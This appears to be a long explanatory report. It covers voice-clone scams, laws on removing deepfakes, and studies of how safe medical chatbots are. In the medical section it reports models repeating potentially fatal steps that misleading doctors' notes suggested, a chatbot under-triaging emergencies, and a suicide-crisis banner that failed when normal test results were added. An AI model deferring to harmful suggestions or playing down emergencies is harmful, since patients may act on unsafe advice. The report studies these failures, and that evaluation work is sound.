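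Deborah Del Mastro's five hours on the phone show why people need to agree on an identity check beforehand. According to Arshad, the supposed daughter sobbed, "I love you, mom, I'm so sorry, I'm so scared", and then the caller cut her off. That left Del Mastro only a few seconds of panicked speech to judge, as it would have left a detector, and Barrington and colleagues found that people do worse with short clips.

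The man then told her not to speak, so she couldn't ask for a code word. A family can plan for this by agreeing that anyone in real trouble will try to say the word unprompted. Not hearing it would then have been a reason to check, though not proof that the call was fake, since a real victim might be too frightened to remember the word.

Hanging up would have felt to Del Mastro like risking her daughter's life, and advice that ignores this is unlikely to work. But she could have texted her daughter without speaking, or texted another relative to ask them to ring her daughter. This would probably have added little risk even if the kidnapping had been real. A family that had talked about such calls beforehand would have been more likely to think of it.

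An employee at each place where the victim wired money could have asked whether someone was telling her to keep the payment secret. She would have to be able to answer by nodding or writing a note. She learned the truth the same day, so holding each transfer until the next day would have saved the money, which she doesn't expect to get back.

### When someone calls a real recording fake

General suspicion also makes real recordings easier to deny. If any recording might be synthetic, a politician taped taking a bribe can claim the tape is fake. Researchers call this advantage the liar's dividend, and Erscoi and Kinnunen link it to how much synthetic media people now see.

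Experiments suggest that the worry is reasonable. Lavan's two groups of listeners heard the same real recordings, but better fakes made the real voices less believable: listeners called 81% of them human when they heard them among generic AI voices, and only 62% when they heard them among good clones. Ivory and colleagues cite face-recognition training that made people more sceptical without making them more accurate. Telling the public to look for signs of fakery could have the same effect, which would help liars dismiss real recordings as fake but do little to stop fraud.

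A detector can't easily settle such a dispute. Suppose a journalist thinks a photograph is equally likely to be real or fake, and a detector with a 1% false positive rate doesn't flag it. If the detector misses 5% of fakes, the chance that the photograph is real rises to 95%. If it misses 29%, as the best commercial image detector did in Chandra's test, the chance rises only to 77%, which is far too uncertain to support an accusation of bribery.

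Tracing where a file came from is usually more informative. Chandra's labelling team looked for the original source, compared short clips with the full-length video, and checked the work of professional fact-checkers. The team leader reviewed a sample of their decisions and reversed a verdict of real or fake for only 2.1% of the videos and 0.6% of the audio clips. Those figures exclude some of the hardest cases, because the team could also answer "unknown". A newspaper should allow itself the same answer. For the bribery tape, a reporter would want the original file, the name of whoever recorded it, and evidence that the two people met that day.

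The politician may also be telling the truth, and can hardly prove that a conversation never took place, so it would be unfair to treat a denial as suspicious in itself. But a specific denial is more useful than a general remark about AI, because others can check it. If he says he was abroad that day, for example, they can look for travel records.

Call-back rules largely avoid this problem because they apply to requests rather than to recordings in general. An employee who rings the finance director before every large payment to a new account doesn't have to think the director's message was fake, or become more suspicious of everything else she hears. The director also has no reason to take offence.

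## Removing impersonations and enforcing rights in a likeness

Calling back protects the person who receives a fake call but does little for the person being imitated, whose face or voice may already be in a public post that strangers are copying. US law now gives her a fairly quick way to remove a sexual fake. For other fakes, her options depend heavily on the platform, the state and the country.

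### Making a complaint

A victim should save the evidence before complaining, because a successful complaint may leave her unable to retrieve it. She needs the web address, the account name, the date and a screenshot of the post. She should also download the file if she can, since a screenshot loses the provenance record that might identify the generator. Sexual images of children are an exception because keeping a copy can be a crime, so a parent should note the address and leave the copying to the police.

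Next she should use the platform's form for that kind of content. For sexual images, Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's guide for platforms, says a valid request under the US Take It Down Act must include a physical or electronic signature, enough information to find the image, a short statement that she believes in good faith that it is non-consensual, and her contact details. She should list every copy she knows of and keep the request number. If the platform does nothing for 48 hours, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) says she should report the platform to the agency.

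A victim should also report threats, blackmail and images of children to the police, and call the bank about any lost money. She should be wary of anyone who offers to solve the problem for a fee. In October 2026 a federal court temporarily halted a "sextortion relief" business after the FTC (2026) alleged that it misled blackmail victims into believing it would identify the criminals and end the attacks.

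### Checking the claim and finding copies

If a request reaches the platform at 6 p.m. on Friday, the deadline is 6 p.m. on Sunday, so the platform needs weekend reviewers. When the request is complete and the picture is plainly sexual, it is usually best to hide the picture at once and resolve any doubts in the remaining time, because the platform can restore it later but can't recall copies people have already made.

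The platform then has to look for copies. An ordinary hash finds only identical files. Fingerprints called perceptual hashes change only slightly when someone compresses or lightly crops a picture, so software can count the digits that differ and treat a small difference as a match. Suppose each fingerprint has 64 binary digits and the platform allows up to t differences. If the fingerprints of unrelated pictures were random, the chance of a false match between two of them would be

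P(t) = [C(64, 0) + C(64, 1) + … + C(64, t)] / 2⁶⁴

where C(64, k) is the number of ways to choose k digits out of 64. For t = 10 this is about one in 100 million. That sounds negligible, but against a list of a million removed images, about 1% of innocent uploads would match something. With t = 5, the figure is about one innocent upload in 2.2 million, though the platform would miss more altered copies. Real photographs resemble each other more than random numbers do, so the true error rates would be higher. A platform could block very close matches automatically and send looser ones to a reviewer.

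Inside Privacy reports that the FTC advises platforms to consider using hashes, or digital fingerprints, to stop removed images from reappearing, and to share those hashes with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and StopNCII.org. StopNCII.org lets adults create the hash on their own devices, so they don't have to send the image to anyone.

Finally, the platform should tell both the victim and the poster what it decided. If the poster appeals, for example with a signed release, a different reviewer should consider the appeal. Orrick also recommends accepting requests from people without an account, which matters because a fake can appear on a service its subject has never used.

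### What the Take It Down Act covers

President Trump signed the Act on May 19, 2025. Its criminal part, which prohibits knowingly publishing non-consensual intimate images, took effect immediately. Almost every state already had criminal deepfake laws, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Since May 19, 2026, platforms have had to remove an image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request, or face civil penalties of $53,088 per violation (FTC, 2026). The FTC enforces this duty, and the Act doesn't give victims a right to sue the platform.

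The Act covers real images and "digital forgeries", but only intimate ones, which roughly means nudity or sexual conduct. A forgery must also look authentic to a reasonable person. Many of the pictures that users requested from Grok probably fall outside the Act, because a bikini usually covers too much of the body for an image to meet the definition. The Act also does not cover a cloned voice on its own.

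A "covered platform" is a public service that primarily provides a forum for users' content, or one that regularly publishes or hosts non-consensual intimate images, according to National Law Review. Broadband and email providers are exempt. ZwillGen's *TAKE IT DOWN Compliance* (2026), a law firm's guide, points out that the Act doesn't define "primarily", so it's unclear whether collaboration tools and hosting services are covered.

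### The first months of enforcement

The FTC wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, shortly before the deadline. The day after it, the FTC warned 12 "nudify" services, which turn pictures of clothed people into fake nudes, that they seemed to have no process for requesting removal. The removal duty is an odd way to pursue these services, because it would not stop a site that added a complaint form from continuing to make fake nudes. The FTC stated in its template that the letters were not a formal finding of a violation.

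Criminal enforcement has gone further. NCOSE's *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*, by a campaign group that lobbied for the law, describes the first conviction, in April 2026. A 37-year-old man who had put more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based models on his phone pleaded guilty to publishing digital forgeries. A ban from one of those tools would have done little to stop him. In June, the authorities seized two websites that published fake nudes, a seizure also covered in TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). None of these actions penalised a mainstream platform for missing the 48-hour deadline, so they are weak evidence of how often platforms meet it.

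### The risk of false complaints

Fast removal also helps people who want to suppress lawful material. An ex-partner could report an adult performer's own work, or a politician could report a newsworthy photograph. The Act gives the poster no right of appeal and sets no penalty for a false request. ZwillGen finds it unclear whether a request is "valid" once the form is complete, or only if the image is non-consensual. On the first reading, a platform would have to remove an image it believed to be lawful.

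The penalties push in the same direction. Let p be the chance that a complaint is justified, q the chance that the FTC penalises a failure to remove, and v what the post is worth to the platform. Removing it is cheaper whenever

p × q × $53,088 > v

If a post is worth $1 to the platform and the FTC penalises one in a thousand failures to remove, the platform saves money by removing any post with more than about a 2% chance of being non-consensual. The Act also protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith where a violation seems apparent, but it has no matching protection for those that leave doubtful material up.

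This bias toward removal is mostly defensible for sexual images. A performer whose video is wrongly taken down for a few days loses some income, while a schoolteacher whose fake nude stays up may never be able to get rid of the copies people saved. The Act could still do more to discourage abuse, for instance by penalising knowingly false removal requests. The bias is much harder to defend if Congress extends removal to all realistic fakes, including political ones.

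### The NO FAKES Act

The NO FAKES Act would give everyone a federal property right in their voice and visual likeness, but it has not become law. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports that the committee approved it by voice vote on June 18, 2026, with support from YouTube, TikTok and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. On September 30, Senator Marsha Blackburn asked the full Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, but Senator Ted Cruz objected. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that Cruz was worried about satire and the AI-generated images that President Trump shares. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

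The committee's text of the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would hold liable anyone who knowingly publishes an unauthorised "digital replica", a highly realistic computer-generated copy of a person's voice or appearance. Labelling the replica as AI-generated would not be a defence. A tool's supplier would be liable only if the tool is mainly designed to make unauthorised copies of specific people, has little other commercial use, or is marketed for that purpose. Platforms would have to remove a replica as soon as feasible after a valid notice, and those that mainly host users' uploads would also have to remove later uploads with the same digital fingerprint. The bill exempts news, documentaries, commentary, satire and parody, unless the replica is sexually explicit.

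The bill has safeguards that the Take It Down Act lacks. Someone who sends a knowingly false notice would owe at least $25,000, and a sender who failed to consider in good faith whether the material is satire or news would be treated as knowing the notice was false. The poster could also file a counter-notice. The platform could then restore the material after waiting at least 14 days, unless the complainant sued.

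These safeguards favour the complainant, though. She can sign electronically, but the poster needs a physical signature witnessed by a notary. The Free Speech Coalition's *NO FAKES Act of 2026 (US S.4591)* objects that this is stricter than the requirement in copyright disputes. The complainant also gets a copy of the counter-notice, which must include the poster's address, so an anonymous satirist would have to give his name and address to the person he mocked. A sketch removed ten days before an election would stay down until after the vote.

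Platforms would have little reason to take his side. One that made no good-faith effort to follow the rules could owe up to $750,000 per work, and even one that did make that effort could owe $25,000. The bill limits liability to actual damages if the platform reasonably believed that the material wasn't a digital replica. That limit doesn't seem to help a platform that recognised a replica but reasonably thought it was satire. Amy Bos of the industry group NetChoice told Roll Call that the bill would give platforms a financial incentive to remove too much lawful content. Extending the reasonable-belief rule to satire and news would be a simple improvement.

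### Existing rights in a voice or face

Many US states already protect a person's likeness. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, a model for the federal bill, covers both recordings and imitations of a voice. It also applies to tools whose main purpose is unauthorised copying. Older law can also help. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), a federal appeals court let the singer Bette Midler sue over a car advertisement in which another singer imitated her. In *Lehrman v. Lovo* (2025), a federal judge in New York allowed two voice actors to pursue state-law claims against a company they said had sold clones of their voices.

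Minnesota went further by banning nudification technology itself. xAI sued to block the law in July 2026. Masnick (2026), a technology writer, thinks such apps deserve contempt but considers the law far too broad and probably unconstitutional.

The FTC's impersonation rule, in force since April 2024, prohibits posing as a government agency or a business. That year the agency also proposed extending it to the impersonation of individuals, but the rule's title still names only government and businesses. In September 2026, according to Newsroom America, the FTC asked for comments on whether to update the rule to deal with advertising systems that may spread impersonation scams.

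Denmark's government proposed in 2025 to amend the copyright act so that anyone could object to realistic digital imitations of their voice, face or other features. The government planned for the amendment to take effect on March 31, 2026, but parliament may have adopted a different version. The proposal's exception for satire would not cover misinformation that seriously endangers other people's rights or interests.

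The UK has concentrated on sexual images. In England and Wales, sharing a sexual deepfake without consent has been a crime since January 2024, and creating or requesting one has been a crime since February 2026. The definition is broader than the American one because it includes people shown only in underwear. The government also announced plans in February 2026 for a rule requiring removal within 48 hours.

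| Law | Content | Who is liable | Satire and news | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act | Intimate images, real or fake | Publisher; platform that ignores a valid request | No clear exception to the removal duty | Removal, civil penalties, prosecution |
| NO FAKES Act (bill) | Realistic copies of voice or appearance | Publisher, some tools, platform after notice | Exempt unless sexually explicit | Removal, damages, court orders |
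| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Name, image and voice, including imitations | User or publisher, some tools | Exempt where the First Amendment protects them | Damages, profits, court orders |
| FTC impersonation rule | Posing as a business or government | Impersonator | None listed, but covers only commercial deception | FTC action, penalties, refunds |
| Danish proposal | Realistic imitations of personal features | Whoever publishes them | Satire and social criticism, with limits | Removal, compensation |
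| English offences | Sexual images, real or fake | Sharer or creator | A reasonable excuse is a defence | Prosecution |

### A cloned voice in a false advertisement

Suppose a supplement seller uses an ordinary voice-cloning service to copy a Tennessee cardiologist's voice from a recorded lecture. He then pays a social media platform to run an advertisement that shows pictures of the bottle while her cloned voice recommends his pills.

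| Law | The seller | The cloning service | The platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act | No | No | No |
| NO FAKES Act, if passed | Yes | Probably not | If it fails to act on a valid notice |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Yes | Probably not | Uncertain |
| FTC impersonation rule | If the voice claims to speak for her hospital | Not directly | Not directly |
| Danish proposal, for a Danish doctor | Yes | Probably not | Removal after a complaint |
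| English sexual-image offences | No | No | No |

In theory, it is easy to bring a case against the seller. Even if he never mentions the doctor's hospital, the FTC can act against him under its general power over deceptive advertising. An English doctor would have to argue that the seller had falsely claimed her endorsement, an argument that is easier for a celebrity whose endorsement has commercial value.

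The cloning service mostly avoids liability under these laws because it has many lawful uses. Unauthorised copying doesn't become its main purpose just because it can clone voices without checking consent, so the laws give a careless general-purpose service little reason to improve its checks.

The platform's liability under Tennessee law depends on Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from most claims over what others post. Section 230 has an exception for intellectual property claims, but US courts disagree about whether it covers claims based on state rights in a likeness. The NO FAKES Act would settle this for claims brought under the Act by classifying it as an intellectual property law.

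For now, the cardiologist's quickest option is the platform's own form for reporting false advertisements, even if her legal claim against the platform is weak. She should also send the clip to the likely cloning services, in case one can find it in its log and close the account. If the seller is a company in Nashville, a lawyer can seek a court order and the seller's profits under the ELVIS Act. If the seller is abroad and using a false name, that claim may be of little use, and he can upload a slightly edited advertisement the next day. If the new version didn't match the old fingerprint, she would have to send another notice, even under the NO FAKES Act.

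## Testing how safe medical answers are

Unlike people who see a fake of themselves, someone who gets bad medical advice often can't tell, so a deployer has to find dangerous answers before they reach patients. Exam questions are the easiest test to run, but models already get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams. Exam questions also include every fact needed for the answer, which patients rarely provide. A safety test has to check what an answer leaves out and how urgently it tells the person to see a doctor. Ideally, it also measures what the person does next.

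### Cases scored by specialists

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a detailed test of the advice itself in *First, do NOHARM*. They started from written questions that doctors at Stanford Health Care had sent to specialists, chose 100 cases in ten fields, and altered details so that nobody could identify the patients. Specialists then picked ten changes to each case, such as an extra item of medical history, that shouldn't affect the right advice. The 100 original cases and their variants give the NOHARM test 1,100 tasks.

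To score free-text answers, the team used eight language models to generate good and bad actions a doctor might take in each case, then merged the duplicates, leaving 4,249 options. Three doctors independently rated each option from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more means a good answer should include the action, so leaving it out is an error of omission. A rating of 3 or less means that recommending the action is an error of commission. Ratings further from 5 indicate greater potential harm, and an error counts as severe only if all three doctors rated it severe.

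In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a serious reaction after an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab. The reaction has passed, her next dose is due in two weeks and she wants to continue. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the dose, involving her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergist, and the automatic grader found no errors in this answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, advised going ahead with a slower infusion, protective drugs beforehand and close monitoring.

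The main score gives mild, moderate and severe items weights of 1, 8 and 24. Precision, P, is the weighted share of an answer's recommendations that the doctors thought appropriate. Recall, R, is the weighted share of the appropriate actions that the answer includes. The score combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the melanoma case has four appropriate actions, with invented ratings in parentheses: cancelling the dose (24), referral to an allergist (8), a list of emergency warning signs (8) and blood tests (1). An answer that recommends cancelling the dose and doing the blood tests has a precision of 1 and a recall of 25/41, so it scores 0.76. It contains no errors, but the patient could go home without knowing when to call an ambulance. An answer that lists the warning signs but recommends giving the dose, a severe error, has a precision of 8/32 and a recall of 8/41, so it scores 0.22.

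Wu and colleagues focused on 20 recent general models and four tools built for doctors. The doctors' tools use retrieval, meaning they look up medical documents and base their answers on them. Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases had potential for severe harm, and the doctors' tools had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which a reviewer who only looks for false statements would miss.

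Some of these omissions are less alarming than they sound. The grader often counted an action as missing if the answer implied it without stating it, and many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might add without being told. The percentages describe what could happen if someone followed the written plan exactly, rather than how many patients come to harm.

Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of the cases, more than any model's advice did. So a deployer can't assume that refusing all medical questions is safe. But 37% is an easy standard to beat, because each of these patients already had a doctor trying to help.

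The questions also came from doctors, who had chosen the relevant facts and used the right terms. A patient asking about a rash may not think to mention a new drug. NOHARM is therefore better evidence about tools for clinics than about public chatbots. *No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) cites a review of 222 questions from patients, in which doctors judged 5% to 13% of the answers unsafe, depending on the chatbot. That review used models from the time of GPT-4o, so the rates may be lower now.

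Wu and colleagues also tested whether AI advice helps doctors. Each of the 101 generalists they recruited wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. The plans scored higher when the doctors had access to AI, but still lower than those of many AI systems working alone. Doctors who used the model exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with it per case and left out many of its good suggestions. If they had added all of its suggestions, their plans would have scored higher than both their actual plans and the model's. The scoring may explain part of the gap, because it rewards a complete list and a busy doctor may not write down what seems obvious.

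### What people do with the answers

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 adults in the UK everyday medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a student who gets a terrible headache at the cinema. The participants had to choose among five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had in mind. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's.

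| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | Odds 1.76 times those of the model users | No significant difference from the model users |

The odds ratio implies that at most about 48% of the control group named a relevant condition. People using the models therefore did worse than the control group at working out what was wrong, and about the same at deciding where to go. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

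The conversations show why people didn't benefit more from the models' knowledge. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of them, partly because people left out important facts. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the user never supplied the rest. People also had trouble choosing among the conditions the models suggested. On average, a model named 2.21 conditions, of which 34% were correct, and only 39% of the conditions in people's final answers were correct.

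Small differences in wording could lead to very different advice. Two people gave GPT-4o similar descriptions of the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. Only one said that the headache had come on suddenly, a detail a doctor would have asked about. The model told that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Tests without real users did not reliably predict these failures. On exam questions about the same conditions, models sometimes scored above 80% where people using them scored below 20%. The researchers also had GPT-4o play the patients. These simulated patients chose the right level of care 57% of the time, and their scores on each scenario only weakly predicted real people's scores. For naming conditions, the two sets of scores were unrelated. A deployer who tests only with simulated patients could easily think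 a product works when it doesn't.

The trial has two important limits. The participants were acting, so they felt no pain or fear and couldn't notice symptoms that the scenario left out. The models also date from 2024. Newer models have more medical knowledge and may produce better questions, so the 34.5% figure doesn't measure how a 2026 chatbot performs. But more medical knowledge alone might not help much, since the 2024 models could already identify the right condition in nearly every scenario.

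A small test suggests that newer models still have the problem. For *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) wrote four scripts that begin with vague messages. One starts "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning", and the patient reveals only later that they take insulin for diabetes and have skipped a dose. In July 2026 the researchers sent these scripts to three models, chosen to resemble ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In 9 of the 12 conversations, the model gave home-care advice in its first reply. After the vomiting message, none of the models asked about long-term illness or medicines.

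A short instruction to ask questions first reduced the count from 9 to 0, but only one model in three then asked the vomiting patient about illness or medicines. The instruction changed the order of the conversation more reliably than it uncovered the decisive fact. Each script ran only once per model and condition, so the counts are examples and can't be used to estimate rates.

### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

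OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. The following month, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that the chatbot under-triaged 52% of emergencies, advising less urgent care than the patients needed. This is probably the best-known figure on medical chatbot safety, and it is easy to misread.

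The researchers wrote each of 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests. They varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles such as lack of insurance, and whether friends or family had played down the symptoms. This made 16 variants of each of the 60 versions, or 960 in all. ChatGPT Health had to answer each with a letter: A for monitoring at home, B for a doctor within weeks, C for a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or D for the emergency department.

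Only four vignettes were clear emergencies, and they covered just asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. Each vignette had 16 variants, giving 64 answers. Of these, 33 were C instead of D, an under-triage rate of 52%, and 28 of the 33 were for asthma. In a supplementary test of 128 variants, the chatbot sent every patient with a stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis or torn aorta to the emergency department. Including these answers would cut the under-triage rate to 17%, so the rate depends largely on which illnesses are tested.

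The 64 answers also contain much less information than 64 separate cases would. If each of several vignettes has m variants and answers to the same vignette have a correlation of ρ, then n answers are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In NOHARM, results within a case had a correlation of 0.5 to 0.85. If that held here, the 64 answers would be worth only five to eight independent cases.

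Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much the result depends on the form of the question and answer. They ran one version of each of the 60 vignettes through six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They couldn't test ChatGPT Health because it wasn't available in their region.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
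|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, under the original rules | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The answers behind the 50% were not very reassuring to the patient, although the figure looks like a confirmation of the original result. Without test results, the patient with diabetic ketoacidosis was typically told to check their glucose and ketones now, see someone today, and go to the emergency department if the levels were high or they couldn't check. Two AI graders had to reduce this advice to a single letter, and they often chose C. A doctor who judged two of these answers without knowing the graders' labels considered both safe.

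Requiring models to answer with a letter can also make them look worse. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, Fraile Navarro's team found that Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the letter for emergency care in 0 of 25 runs but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could answer freely. The team first concluded that natural wording restores the models' performance, but withdrew that general claim after the larger experiment. Because the models produced new answers for each format, the experiment can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the graders scored it.

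Neither side's figure estimates how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in practice. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that a single letter can't capture hedged advice, but argue that their test was generous because real people leave out symptoms. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reply, reasonably, that real people can also answer follow-up questions, which the original test didn't allow. On the single version of each vignette that Fraile Navarro and colleagues used, ChatGPT Health's published answers missed one of four emergencies, far too small a sample to give a useful rate. Nobody can repeat the original test to settle the matter, because the version of ChatGPT Health it used is no longer available.

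Some of the original findings are better supported than the headline. When the asthma patient reported only symptoms, ChatGPT Health missed the emergency in 15 of 16 variants by answering C, and the six other models also missed it in most runs. But the doctor who checked Fraile Navarro's results doubted that the case was necessarily an emergency, because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

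The argument about letters doesn't affect a more disturbing finding about suicide. ChatGPT Health is supposed to show people at risk a banner with a crisis line. For a 27-year-old who had thought about taking pills, the banner appeared in all 16 variants without test results and in none of the 16 that added normal blood test results. Normal results don't make suicidal thoughts less dangerous. A deployer could easily test for this kind of failure by adding irrelevant facts to a message and checking whether the safeguard still works.

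### Choosing how cautious to be

A model can recognise an emergency and still advise waiting, because it sets too high a bar for sending people to hospital. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, separated these two steps using Ramaswamy's vignettes. They asked each model for the probability that a patient needed emergency care, and in a separate conversation asked what the patient should do. If a missed emergency is r times as bad as an unnecessary trip to hospital, the best rule is to send the patient whenever the probability exceeds

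1 / (1 + r)

With r = 10, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. With r = 1, it is 50%.

The models were good at ranking patients by risk, with AUCs of 0.95 to 0.99, where 1 is a perfect score. Their recommendations varied much more. ChatGPT Health recommended going to hospital in 48% of emergencies and for about 10% of the other patients. GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro recommended it in 94% to 100% of emergencies and for 12% to 28% of the others.

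The researchers then told GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind ChatGPT Health, that a missed emergency was five or ten times as serious as an unnecessary hospital visit. It caught roughly 50% more emergencies without sending more of the other patients to hospital. A lower threshold would normally send more patients from both groups, so too much caution about sending people to hospital doesn't fully explain the missed emergencies. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's own probabilities would have allowed. Their main analysis also rests on the same four emergency vignettes, though they found a similar but smaller effect in a wider set.

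A deployer needs to choose r deliberately, and the right choice depends on how rare emergencies are among its users. Suppose 10,000 people ask about symptoms and 100 have an emergency. At ChatGPT Health's rates, the service would miss 52 emergencies and send 990 people to hospital unnecessarily. A model that catches 95% of emergencies and has a false positive rate of 20% would miss five and send 1,980 people unnecessarily. It would catch 47 more emergencies but cause 990 more unnecessary trips, or about 21 for each additional emergency caught. That seems worthwhile for meningitis in a city with a hospital nearby, but perhaps not for a mild condition in a place where the trip costs a week's wages.

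Newer results suggest that under-triage varies by product and is less common than the 52% figure implies. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers questions about breathing problems. In that study, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4.7% of cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash 9.3% and Grok 4.1 13.3%. In the 50 high-risk cases, the rates were 8%, 16% and 22%. An average over all cases therefore understates the risk for the people who most need a correct answer.

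### How a wrong suggestion steers the answer

People who ask an AI about symptoms often include their own theory, or a relative's opinion that the symptoms are nothing serious. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the effect of such reassurance on cases where two levels of care were both reasonable. It raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. They report in the abstract that most changes were towards less urgent care, but the split was only 21 to 19, and nearly all the changed recommendations stayed within the range that doctors accepted. The experiment is good evidence that reassurance changes the AI's recommendations, though only weak evidence that it usually makes them dangerous.

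In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) found larger effects when the suggestion came from a doctor. They tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 difficult published cases. Each model listed possible diagnoses by itself, then again after seeing a doctor's notes and being told to do its own analysis. When the doctor's list left out the correct diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 percentage points less often on average. The fall was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro. Good notes raised the rate by 20.4 points, although some of that gain came from copying.

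The misleading notes also proposed harmful next steps. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the steps that independent doctors had rated as potentially fatal. GPT-5 repeated 26% at its highest reasoning setting, and Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11%. Running the same case 20 times and keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half the runs reduced the average repetition rate for potentially fatal steps from 32% to 5%. Telling the model that the doctor was uncertain also helped.

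These suggestions came from doctors, and a model may treat a patient's ideas differently. But Bowen Wan's alleged conversations with ChatGPT began from a similar premise, that she should reduce her medicine without telling her doctor. A test should therefore include messages that propose a dangerous plan and ask only for help with the details. In Hua's scripts, the models corrected such plans in 8 of 9 cases, even without special instructions. This is encouraging, but the danger in those plans was fairly obvious. One, for example, was to go to sleep with symptoms of ketoacidosis.

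### HealthBench and automatic grading

OpenAI developed ChatGPT Health alongside HealthBench, its own test for medical AI. HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations, and an AI model grades the tested model's reply to each one against criteria written by doctors. The conversations include emergencies and are much closer to real use than an exam. But a good score is weaker evidence when the developer designed the test and used it to improve the product. Grading the next reply also can't show whether a frightened person would read it to the end. A test of the model alone could miss faults in the finished product's safeguards, such as the one in the crisis banner.

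Automatic graders make such large tests affordable, but how well they work depends on what they judge. NOHARM's grader checks whether an answer includes particular actions. Its agreement with doctors was 0.80, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, while doctors' agreement with each other was 0.78. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 rated qualities such as clarity and completeness on a six-point scale, and its ratings correlated weakly with doctors' ratings, at about 0.19 on average. One reason may be that the doctors gave nearly everything high marks, which left little variation for a grader to match.

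Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa had five AI models grade medical answers for seven kinds of harm. One model scored social harm at about twice the panel's average, and another scored false or incomplete information at less than half the average. The researchers used the panel's median score, which limits the influence of one odd grader but can't help when most of the graders miss the same problem.

Doctors' ratings of a small sample can make a tool look safer than it is. Heerschap and colleagues compared two triage tools, one of which added fixed rules to a language model. Two doctors rated 40 of each tool's outputs and gave the one without the rules an average of 5.75 out of 6. In a separate test on 10,030 hospital cases, that tool under-triaged 13% of patients, including 67% of those in the most urgent category, though almost always by only one level. The tool with the rules chose the same urgency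 level every time the researchers repeated a case, but it under-triaged 30% of patients.

### Evidence that medical AI helps

*Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (2026) describes a service in daily use. The non-profit Noora Health supports a programme that teaches families in hospitals across nine Indian states to care for mothers and newborns. Families can send questions to nurses, and an AI system flags possible emergencies. An earlier version of the system caught real emergencies faster but raised too many false alarms. In the new version, a language model extracts the symptoms from a message, and written rules determine how urgent it is.

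Since its introduction, the new system has sorted 152,421 messages and flagged 28,535 of them (18.7%) as emergencies. The study reports an over-escalation rate of 17.8% and no increase in missed emergencies. Rules worked well here but made Heerschap's tool worse, so a deployer can't assume that adding them will make a product safer.

These figures measure how well the system sorts messages, not how many mothers or babies it saved. Nurses answer the questions and can overrule the system, so its record is only weak support for a chatbot that works alone. It does suggest that moving urgent messages to the front of the queue is a sensible use of AI where nurses are scarce.

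There is less evidence that chatbots help people who use them without a nurse or doctor. Stories about patients who used a chatbot to diagnose themselves after years of failed appointments are common and sometimes true, but people whose chatbot was wrong have less reason to contact a newspaper. Bean's trial found no benefit over ordinary searching. That result may be out of date, but a deployer that claims its newer product helps should be able to show it in a similar trial.

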